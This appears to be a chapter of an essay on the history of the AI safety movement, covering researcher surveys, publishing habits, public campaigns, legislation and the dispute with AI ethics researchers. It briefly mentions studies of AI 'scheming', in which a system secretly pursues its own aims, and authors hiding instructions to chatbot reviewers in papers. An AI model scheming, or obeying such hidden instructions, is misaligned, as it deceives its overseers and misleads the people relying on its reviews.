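A graduate student could study each of these problems with the systems of 2016, and that was a better answer to Ng's complaint than any argument about timing. The covered-up mess is also a small version of one of Yudkowsky's old worries, that a machine will do what its makers specified rather than what they wanted. The paper left out the claims that had put researchers off, such as a sudden leap in intelligence, but those claims were also much of the reason for urgency.

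Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened two months later, led by Russell and with a large grant from Open Philanthropy. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed in October. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes both as part of a wave of new groups, including several working on fairness and accountability. It also reports that 4,500 AI and robotics researchers have signed a July 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, which suggests that many in the field were willing to warn the public about AI when the danger seemed close and the request was specific.

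The academic route therefore worked, though late and with funding from some of the same donors. Its main text came largely from people who already knew the community and had argued with MIRI for years.

### What surveys of researchers found

The earliest evidence of what AI experts thought comes from Alexander Kruel, who interviewed 37 of them in 2011 and 2012. He asked how likely human extinction was if somebody built a badly designed AGI that could modify itself. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, most seem to have found extinction implausible. Pat Hayes answered "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Others said less than 1% or near zero. Michael Dyer, by contrast, was certain that people would lose their dominance and thought their survival would depend on whether their "robot masters" chose to keep some of them.

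Some of these experts did not think AGI was remote. Among the 20 who gave full estimates, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2035. They were not a random sample, and many worked on AGI, which probably made the dates earlier. But their answers suggest that Ng's reason for not worrying was only one of several. Kruel's wording may also have put some researchers off. One LessWrong reader warned him that such loaded questions could make them less receptive to serious arguments.

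In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey, asking people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences about the long-run effects of human-level AI. About a fifth replied, or 352 people. Their median estimate was a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in late 2023 with 2,778 respondents from more conferences and journals, and the median was still 5%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of these respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

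Opinion about the research changed much more than opinion about the danger. About half of respondents in 2016 wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and by 2023 about 70% did. People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such surveys, so the levels are less reliable than the trend. The biggest change in attitudes to the danger seems to have come before 2016, between the near-zero estimates Kruel received and the first 5% estimate, but the samples and questions differ too much to measure it.

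### Journals, conferences and LessWrong

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered the people worried about existential risk "very fringe". Students are now keen to work on safety, which Saphra calls a "super, super hot topic". Applications to MATS have risen twentyfold, and it is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard.

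Universities have become interested just as the work has become too expensive for them. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Krueger says many researchers believe they have to join a company to study the best systems, though some company employees report having little more access than academics.

Much of the field's work also bypasses the journals and conferences through which academics judge each other. Some researchers publish mainly on LessWrong or on the Alignment Forum, where new members must first win the trust of existing ones. In 2023 Krueger listed on LessWrong the reasons safety researchers outside universities usually gave him for not publishing in the normal way. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that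 they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Only the lack of time is much of a defence. The other answers are those of a group that has stopped trying to convince outsiders. Krueger also warned that some of the writing on LessWrong leads established researchers to conclude that its users are very confident and know very little.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues more convincingly that academic publishing is too slow. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and he says three months at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center points out that somebody who expects AGI within two years will not want to spend that time writing papers. Peer review in machine learning has also deteriorated. Overworked reviewers have been giving papers to ChatGPT to review, and a leading conference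 has had to condemn the practice and ban authors from hiding instructions to the chatbot in their papers.

Most machine-learning researchers now post their papers online before review, so safety researchers are not unusual in doing the same. Slow journals are a good reason to post early, but they do not explain why some work never reaches critics outside the community, since a paper already online can still be submitted to a conference.

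Some critics think this is already harming the field. Researchers who study language complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover methods published years ago. In 2025 a group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own, with the ape-language experiments of half a century ago, in which enthusiasts read too much into the animals' behavior. The group took the risk of scheming seriously and for that reason wanted stricter standards.

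Peer review would not be enough to meet those standards. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for independent checks in ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited a replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the result is statistically compatible with as many as 28% of alignment papers citing such a check. The pilot included no ordinary machine-learning papers for comparison, so it cannot show that alignment research is worse than the rest of the field.

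### Ngo's case against adapting

Richard Ngo thinks the field tried too hard to please academics. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, he argues that machine-learning and alignment researchers long used different basic concepts. In classic machine learning, a researcher gives a system its goal through a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour. Alignment researchers talked about instructing an AI in ordinary language, which hardly made sense in those terms. Their worry about "situational awareness", a system's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it, did not fit either.

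Ngo recalls that explaining such ideas was slow and unrewarding before there was striking evidence for them. Machine-learning researchers raised objections that seemed trivial to him. He suspects that some were looking for reasons to disagree because agreeing would have upset their career plans. Meanwhile, he says, alignment researchers confused themselves by translating their ideas. His main example is "goal misgeneralisation", a name for cases where a system learns the wrong goal from its training. The name implies that there is a correct way to generalise from the training examples, but Ngo thinks the real difficulty is that nobody has clearly defined what that would be.

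He includes one of his own papers among the wasted efforts, and says he and Open Philanthropy were wrong to push for engagement with machine learning. He grants that mainstream researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise and keeping them in touch with existing work. He is less sure about Owain Evans, whose experiments on what language models infer from their training may have benefited from the translation.

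Ngo argues convincingly that translating alignment ideas for academics achieved little. By his own account, machine-learning researchers accepted the ideas of instructions and situational awareness after language models had made both hard to ignore. But this also suggests the ideas were not lost in translation. To show that the field lost its best ones, he would need examples of what alignment researchers could have discovered if they had worked apart from academics, and the candidates are disputed. He admires work that treats a language model as playing a character, or persona. One commenter calls this a set of unfalsifiable stories and thinks ordinary safety work at AI companies does more good. Another says that Anthropic already takes personas seriously and that its recent papers are partly meant to persuade companies that do not, which is the kind of translation Ngo regrets.

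MIRI probably made fewer concessions to machine learning than any other group, but was still disappointed with its newer research. Ngo continues to think highly of its work on agent foundations. An early contributor to agent foundations also loves the subject, but calls it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, with little connection to the AI systems companies are now building.

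## The late appeal to the public

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people had a reason to ask whether AI was dangerous. The AI risk community had been worrying about this for two decades. It had research groups, donors and friends inside the AI companies, but few spokespeople, almost no organisations an ordinary person could join, and few policies ready for a legislator to adopt. MIRI had cut its public outreach in 2013, and hardly anyone else had taken up the work.

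### Why nobody was ready

In mid-2023, someone who had read LessWrong for ten years asked on the forum why the community had not spent the previous decade training speakers, getting to know politicians and preparing answers to obvious objections.

Several people replied that they had been preparing. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had noticed well-connected guests at "a rich person's party" growing anxious about AI before ChatGPT came out. During 2022 he did much less technical work and wrote introductions to the subject for experts and the public. He held one finished paper for months so that it would appear around the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. A volunteer had spent two and a half years organising the team behind AI Safety Info, a website for beginners. Others pointed to Robert Miles, who had been making YouTube videos about AI risk since 2017, and Kelsey Piper, who had written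 for the news site Vox since 2018. A commenter in Washington knew 10 to 20 people who worked on AI policy, most of whom had started before 2022. The commenter counted limits on China's supply of advanced chips among the policy successes there.

The questioner had heard of almost none of this and found it encouraging. But if someone who had been a reader for ten years had missed it, the general public had certainly missed it too.

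The most common excuse was a shortage of people. A former member of the Oxford institute recalled that an early project to test ways of explaining existential risk to the public stalled because nobody had time for it. The institute had dozens of such topics, and each got about a day a week of one junior person's time. Other commenters said that many in the community had expected a small group to build AGI suddenly, after some clever insight, leaving politicians and voters no chance to react. Some in the community also disliked persuasion. A 2022 contest for short, quotable arguments about AI risk caused a dispute on LessWrong because it seemed too political.

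Individuals did face a real shortage, but the community had chosen whom to recruit and what to fund. One commenter thought that, years earlier, a large donor should have spent up to $1 million on five to ten readable books about AI and other catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

A safety researcher at an AI company gave a better defence. He had expected AI risk to become a mainstream subject but doubted that he could improve a mass debate, so he went where he could advise decision-makers. The change came faster than he expected, and he wished the community had had some "huge asks" ready. Another commenter thought there was nothing to explain, since newspapers were sympathetic, the British government was spending millions on AI safety, and only people who thought an international treaty was essential could call this a failure.

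### What safety experts told McLean

Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean asked 17 people who worked on AI safety about the movement's past mistakes for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). Three said the movement had underestimated what it could achieve through the public and policy. Eight called it too insular, but only two of these wanted more contact with universities. Six thought it communicated badly with outsiders.

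These numbers are small, given how well known the interviews later became. McLean let interviewees raise their own topics, so the other 14 did not necessarily disagree about the public. He chose interviewees partly because they held varied opinions and were easy to reach. Nobody from MIRI was available, although many of the criticisms were about MIRI. The critics also disagreed about what to do instead. Four thought some campaigners sounded too extreme, and three opposed any campaign for a pause in AI development.

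The interviews are more useful for understanding why the field dismissed governments. Jamie Bernardi blamed a general mistrust of government among rationalists, little faith that countries could cooperate, and a dislike of consensus views. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, suspected that people had wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. As a campaigner, she had a reason to say so, but the early record partly supports her. In 2010, Yudkowsky and his colleagues doubted that a treaty would hold, and they then turned to mathematics without testing whether any politician would listen.

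Richard Ngo told McLean that the field's fundraising, secrecy, and pursuit of influence in companies and governments looked to outsiders like a bid for power. He thought the field should have earned trust by explaining the danger openly. The old strategy had created distrust that better publicity alone could not remove, because people who had heard nothing from the community for years had little reason to believe what it said about its motives.

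### Two public statements in 2023

The Future of Life Institute made the first large public appeal in March 2023, with an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. AI ethics researchers objected to the letter's emphasis on future dangers. No leading company paused, and Musk started a new AI company that same year. But the letter did lead newspapers and politicians to discuss a pause.

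Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought six months was far too little. In *Time* magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it by destroying a rogue data centre with an airstrike. Many sympathisers were uncomfortable with the airstrike proposal. According to MIRI, the article was *Time*'s most visited page for a week.

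In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety asked people to sign a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning. So many important people could sign it probably because it didn't commit them to anything.

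The statement also owed something to the older strategy. Company heads who had heard the community's arguments years earlier were now willing to repeat them in public, and a politician could hardly dismiss the risk as science fiction when the people building the technology had signed the statement. Campaigners were still showing it to legislators three years later. However, the same executives kept building more powerful systems, so the public had to judge whether they believed what they had signed.

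### MIRI changes course

In early 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. If governments would not yet agree, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

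Bourgon's two main reasons were that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and that the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. At a Senate forum in 2023, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had opened by asking attendees for their "p(doom)", rationalist slang for the probability of catastrophe. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but it considered every other plan it knew of worse.

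MIRI's surprise shows how little the community had known about the public it had decided not to address, and its low expectations of them were mostly guesses.

One MIRI staff member added a dissent to the announcement of the change, arguing that the institute was better suited to research that would persuade government advisers and company leaders. Supporters wondered whether mathematicians would make good campaigners, and one reader asked why an organisation that needed a much broader audience still published its main views on LessWrong.

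Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, answered that question with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September 2025 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. Soares toured to promote it, and in February 2026 he and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's office in Berkeley. One supporter complained afterwards that AI safety people had wasted much of the book's publicity by explaining that the danger was more complicated than the title suggested.

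Seven months after that meeting, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that their bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it has little chance of passing a Republican Congress. Sanders had been attacking powerful billionaires for decades, so it is hard to know how much the authors changed his mind. But the bill defines superintelligence to include any system able to carry out the "destruction or disempowerment of humanity", which is a concern of MIRI's but not traditionally of the left.

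### ControlAI and the legislators

ControlAI, a campaign group that began in Britain, has tested more directly than anyone else whether politicians will listen. Its staff send cold emails to legislators, meet those who reply, tell them plainly that AI could cause human extinction, and ask for their public support. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, defends it in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026). Policy experts had warned him that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction or binding regulation, and recommended raising current issues instead. He found that most legislators had never heard of the danger, and that persuading them was the easiest step. In little more than a year, the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported the campaign.

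Alfour accuses the rest of the field of inventing clever reasons to avoid telling people the truth, and says it informed the public "10 years too late". A LessWrong critic of his figures counted only 35 of the supporters among the 650 members of the House of Commons. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish assemblies. The critic looked up five of the MPs and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. Another reader thought that signing a vague statement required no real persuasion, unlike passing a law that would stop companies making a great deal of money.

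ControlAI has since asked for more. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how it first raised general awareness and then made the case for a ban. The group drafted a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government refused, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law.

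The campaign has also spread abroad. The *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counts 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices briefed by March 2026, and credits the group's work with a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares its recruitment of British lawmakers with that of eight other campaigns on subjects such as climate change, and recommends it to donors as among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The recommendation is based on how quickly politicians sign up. Alfour has shown that the experts were wrong about what politicians would tolerate hearing, but he has not yet shown that hearing it makes them act against a government's wishes.

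### Protest groups

PauseAI, which began in 2023, holds demonstrations and gives ordinary people something to join. One of its British campaigns, against Google DeepMind, made national headlines in 2025. But protests about superintelligence remain small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a march on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly earnest white men. The organisers wanted chief executives to promise to pause if everyone else did, a sensible demand that doesn't work well as a slogan.

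The following month somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about existential risk and posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat. PauseAI condemned the attack, but many people on social media applauded it. Transformer argues that an organised movement gives angry people a better alternative to violence, noting that decades of climate activism produced little such violence. That is plausible, but the attack also gave opponents an easy way to discredit peaceful campaigners.

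### What the public thinks, and why

Most Americans are now uneasy about AI. In an October 2026 poll, 64% of adults thought it was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Voters in both parties shared the concern. About eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the same proportion for protecting workers. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, which Our World in Data cites, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

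The campaigners probably caused only a small share of this unease. When the research group Seismic polled people in 2025 about a range of AI worries, existential risk came last in every demographic group. If the campaigns had caused most of the unease, extinction should rank higher. People can be troubled by extinction when a pollster mentions it and still spend far more time worrying about work. A truck driver in Minnesota, interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders, imagined driverless lorries running up and down his motorway day and night, a worry he could have had without hearing from the campaigners.

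Other influences are harder to separate. People have used chatbots, argued about new data centres near their homes and grown up with films about murderous machines. By September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were asking for a slowdown, and voters may have found them more credible than protesters. Some of those executives had learned the argument from the community, so the community may have influenced the public indirectly through them, though no poll can measure how much. The campaigns' clearest effect has been on legislators, who now have bills to support.

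### Would an earlier appeal have worked?

A mass campaign before 2015 would almost certainly have failed. No product gave people a reason to care, and voters thought far more about the economy and health care. The early rationalists were also unusually bad at politics, as some of them admit, and one LessWrong commenter thought that trying harder might only have produced more events like the Puerto Rico conference. John Sherman, a television producer from Baltimore who now runs a campaign group, took up the cause after reading Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. The same article probably would not have converted him in 2010, when he was unlikely to have used any AI more impressive than an automated telephone menu.

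Briefing politicians might have gone a little better, since it needs only a few interested people. But ControlAI's most useful evidence is the 2023 statement, and before 2015 there were no heads of leading AI companies to sign one like it. An early campaigner could have cited I. J. Good, some philosophy papers and the Singularity Summit instead.

The stronger complaint concerns 2015 to 2022, when the warning had famous supporters and Open Philanthropy had money. For a few million dollars, the community could have trained speakers, commissioned readable books and written model laws, without needing to win over the public straight away. Fear of starting a race was no longer much of a reason to hold back, since OpenAI's founders had already heard the warning.

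### Does the movement need ordinary people?

Transformer argues that the field still consists largely of insiders talking to each other, and that it should ally with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance, deepfakes and data centres. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, expects Congress to legislate on AI eventually and to listen to whichever groups have organised. He blames both these grievances and the risk of extinction on a few billionaires whom nobody can hold to account. Sherman talks of taking "side roads" to reach the main subject.

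Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, had already argued against this in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, published two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He thinks useful policies change too often for a crowd to follow. A movement formed around pausing at the level of GPT-4, for example, would now be demanding something unworkable. He expects that people who joined because they disliked technology companies would gradually take over the movement, and it would stop campaigning about extinction. Visible organising could also make real public support look manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht believes they did so because the opposition looked genuine. He also fears that the public would judge careful experts by the protesters' worst behaviour. He prefers separate groups with narrow aims, such as the youth organisation Encode,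 which has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

His first objection is weaker now. He wrote that AI safety had no single goal as large and simple as Britain's departure from the European Union, but a ban on superintelligence is now such a goal, and bills in London and Washington contain it. His warning about capture is more serious. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little in common between striking Hollywood writers, neighbours fighting a data centre and researchers worried about the singularity. Coalition members will probably compromise on extinction first if it is the worry they care about least.

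Most Americans already want the government to keep AI under control, however, and that general sympathy has not been enough to make Congress do much. One of Transformer's readers pointed out that a coalition built mainly on the left would also struggle with the present administration, and Sanders and Casar are both progressives. Few Americans in the October poll thought either party had an advantage on AI, so campaigners still have some time to recruit conservatives before the subject becomes partisan.

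## The rift with AI ethics researchers

AI ethics researchers study harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, and they were asking governments to restrain AI companies well before ChatGPT. This made them look like obvious allies for a broader campaign, but many of them see the AI risk community as part of the problem, largely because of who funds it.

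### Separate beginnings

AI ethics grew out of studies of systems already in use, while AI safety started from an argument about machines that did not yet exist. Ethics researchers found, for example, that face-analysis programs made more errors for some groups of people than for others, and that a health-care algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra help. The two main AI ethics conferences began in 2018.

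The fields also explain failure differently, as Roytburg and Miller describe in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). When a system does harm, safety researchers tend to suspect that its makers gave it the wrong objective. Ethics researchers ask who chose the objective and whose interests it serves, and look for the cause in the institutions around the system. Safety researchers therefore work on better training and testing, while ethics researchers want audits, regulation and a say for the people affected. Ethics researchers commonly complain that worrying about unlikely disasters takes money and talent away from helping real victims, while engineers complain that a call for "justice" doesn't tell them what to change in a model.

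A few people tried early on to work in both fields, but such work was rare. In 2019 Jess Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya examined when researchers should hold back AI work that others might misuse, and counted the concentration of power among the dangers to weigh. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), whose lead researcher was an intern at an organisation devoted to existential risk, argued that the AI of the day could already make existing sources of existential risk worse, so the two subjects overlapped even without superintelligence. The quarrel between the two fields had already begun by then.

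### From Google to the pause letter

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's research on ethical AI. With the linguist Emily Bender and others, they wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which warned about the risks of ever larger language models, including the prejudice the models absorb from text on the internet. A "stochastic parrot" strings words together by probability, without understanding them. Google objected to the paper, and Gebru lost her job that December. Google said she resigned, but she says she was fired. Google fired Mitchell within months.

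The AI risk community had no part in this. But Google also owned DeepMind, whose founders often talked about safety, and ethics researchers could see which kind of concern the company was comfortable with. When *Rolling Stone* later asked Geoffrey Hinton, who had also worked at Google, about the risks Gebru had described, he said that machines replacing people was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

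Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which is independent of the companies. In late 2022, weeks after FTX collapsed, she published the essay "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'" in *Wired*. The collapse helped her case because it revealed that the largest new donor to AI safety had been spending his customers' money. Roytburg and Miller cite the essay as a leading statement of the complaint that a focus on distant risks diverts money and talent from people AI already harms.

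The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The statement attributed the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and argued that regulators should therefore demand transparency and accountability and stop companies from exploiting workers. It also objected to the letter's talk of imagined "powerful digital minds". That objection now looks weaker than the rest of the statement, because general-purpose AI systems do a great deal of skilled work.

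Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised it. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Vitalik Buterin had reportedly given the institute far more that year in cryptocurrency, but Musk was better known and had helped to found OpenAI.

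Other critics thought the letter raised the right subjects but disliked how it treated them. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* accepted that misinformation, job losses and safety were real problems, though not in the way the letter implied. After the one-sentence statement on extinction that May, a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

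### The TESCREAL paper

Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made the most sweeping attack in April 2024, in the journal *First Monday*. They criticized a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians were early transhumanists who believed in limitless progress, and cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through the universe. Longtermists think protecting the very distant future is one of the most important things people can do. Torres belonged to these circles for ten years and worked on AI safety before turning against them.

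Gebru and Torres argue that companies pursue AGI because of these ideologies, which they trace to the British and American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say the movement to build AGI has kept the eugenicists' prejudices against poor, disabled and non-white people, and that it uses the language of "safety" to escape accountability. They also argue, on engineering grounds, that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything. They advise researchers to build tools for defined tasks instead, because those tools can be tested.

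The engineering argument is the best part of the paper, and it doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. Yudkowsky, who was on the other side of the dispute, had similar doubts about testing a superintelligent machine.

The history is partly right, since the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) and Bostrom's Oxford institute both grew up close to transhumanism. But wanting to improve one's own body is different from deciding who may have children, and shared origins show little about what someone believes now. Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that without these ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now". This is plausible for Shane Legg and OpenAI, but less so for Demis Hassabis, who had wanted to build powerful AI since he was 17.

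Putting seven movements under one name also obscures their disagreements. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI development, while the investor Marc Andreessen, whom Gebru and Torres include in the group, wants to speed it up. Torres answers that the two camps want much the same future but differ over how to reach it. That may be true of their distant hopes, but they would give opposite advice to somebody deciding whether to regulate an AI company.

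### The argument from patronage

The complaint about money does not depend on eugenics, and it is strongest when critics make it without accusing anyone of lying. Someone who got rich from software may honestly find a future superintelligence more interesting than the programs that cheat workers of their wages today. He gives money to researchers who share his worry. They train others and advise governments, and after some years their list of dangers looks like the opinion of experts. A man arrested because of a faulty face match had no say in that list, and the money and official attention that might have helped him have gone elsewhere. The AI companies lose nothing, because a warning that their product may soon outthink humanity also advertises how capable it is.

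This argument has three steps: people who profit from AI chose which dangers to emphasize, their choice drew money and attention away from people harmed in other ways, and the warnings make the companies look impressive. The quality of the evidence varies considerably between the steps.

### Who chose the dangers?

Yudkowsky was worried about extinction before Peter Thiel offered him any money. The early donors chose which existing worry would grow.

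Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed study of how the AI safety community grew, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They studied the community as an anthropologist might study a laboratory, asking how its members come to share values and ways of producing knowledge through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In their account, a typical recruit is a computer science student who wants to do good. The student joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company and suddenly realises that the same community is shaping what companies, reporters and politicians think about AI.

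Ahmed told Hendrix that the team began in 2022 because of Sam Bankman-Fried. She had known the community as a graduate student at Berkeley, when it was close-knit but marginal, and she wanted to see how sudden money would change it. Some of the money went to computer science professors, who used it to take a semester off teaching and do research. They thought of it as "just a grant" and did not look into the donor's beliefs. She also kept meeting people in effective altruist T-shirts and the like who said they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community.

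This supports a modest version of the first step. Money widened the community's reach, and friendship and career advice also did much to widen it. But Ahmed and colleagues did not study ethics researchers in the same way, so it is hard to know how unusual the safety community is. Ethics researchers also have favourite conferences, shared politics and funders. When somebody posted the abstract on LessWrong, it drew three comments. Two were mainly about how hard it was to read, and none discussed whether it was true.

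The step is much more convincing for the companies themselves, which profit from AI and write their own lists of its dangers. The leading AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangers that would make them add safeguards or stop. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) points out that these lists concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for racial discrimination, however widespread. Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions, and other companies may deal with discrimination in other ways.

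### Did extinction crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the second step on ordinary people. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. In all groups, people worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

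This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern about AI, which extinction uses up. But the critics were mostly complaining about funders and governments, and a foundation has to divide its money between problems even if readers can worry more about both at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the experiments, and contrasts them with the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI make well-documented harms less visible.

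Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the distraction argument into premises and looked for evidence of each. They asked whether talk of extinction had drawn politicians' attention to future AI, and whether that had distracted them from present harms. They found the argument largely unsupported, since attention to present harms had held steady and in some cases grown. This evidence doesn't rule out that concern about discrimination would have grown more without the talk of extinction.

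Published research shows the same ambiguity. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 a year and overtook ethics papers, which rose from 318 to 1,213. Ethics stayed between about 5% and 7% of all papers, so safety accounted for nearly all the growth in the two fields' combined share. At the general AI conferences, which are the most prestigious, ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers by 2025, compared with 6.4% for safety.

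No one knows how these donors would otherwise have spent their money. Thiel liked bold futurist projects, so he probably would not have paid for studies of wage theft. Musk and Jaan Tallinn gave because they feared extinction. Open Philanthropy supported a wide range of causes, so it would have been more likely to fund such research.

The critics have a stronger case about officials' time, which is more limited than donors' money. Jacob Metcalf, who directs a programme on AI at the research institute Data & Society, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist charities were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked how many other views of AI had gone unheard as a result. Around the time of the extinction statement, Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* called for binding rules based on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published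 in October 2022. A year after the Blueprint, Britain's government held its first international summit on AI and called it a safety summit. Nobody has shown that one agenda displaced the other, though the critics had reason to think theirs was losing.

Some safety researchers reply that a person can care about both. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, makes this reply to the *Nature* editorial and adds that a big enough disaster deserves attention even if it is fairly unlikely. The principle is sound, and people apply it when they insure their houses, but it does not settle how to divide a budget between an unlikely disaster and an injustice that is certain. Max Tegmark was blunter when asked on television about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He said that once everybody is extinct, "all these other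 issues cease to even matter". This is true, but it does not answer people who had asked for help with a problem they already had.

### Do the warnings flatter the companies?

The best evidence for the third step is the extinction statement of May 2023, which Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed (Goudarzi, 2023). The statement made their products sound extremely powerful but contained no specific demands of either man.

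The March letter is a useful comparison because it included a request to stop. Communications of the ACM noted that Altman and the heads of Microsoft and Google's parent company did not sign it. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had no AI company to promote, did. If talk of superintelligence were only advertising, the heads of these companies should have liked both documents, but they seem to have liked the warning and disliked the request.

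Many of the people who talk most about superintelligence, such as the campaigners at MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI, want governments to ban or pause work on it, which the companies would hate. The critics might answer that these campaigns have failed so far, while the warnings have worked as advertising, and that the companies have hired many people from the same circles. Both points are fair, but they support only the weaker charge that the companies made good use of the warnings, not that the warnings served the companies all along.

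The critics also disagree among themselves. Mitchell complained that the letter served its backers' interests. Torres thinks the profit motive is at most half the explanation for the leading AI companies, because their founders sincerely believe that superintelligence will save or destroy humanity. If Torres is right, the founders were doing more than cynical advertising, but this is still worrying because sincere believers may be more willing than salesmen to risk other people's lives.

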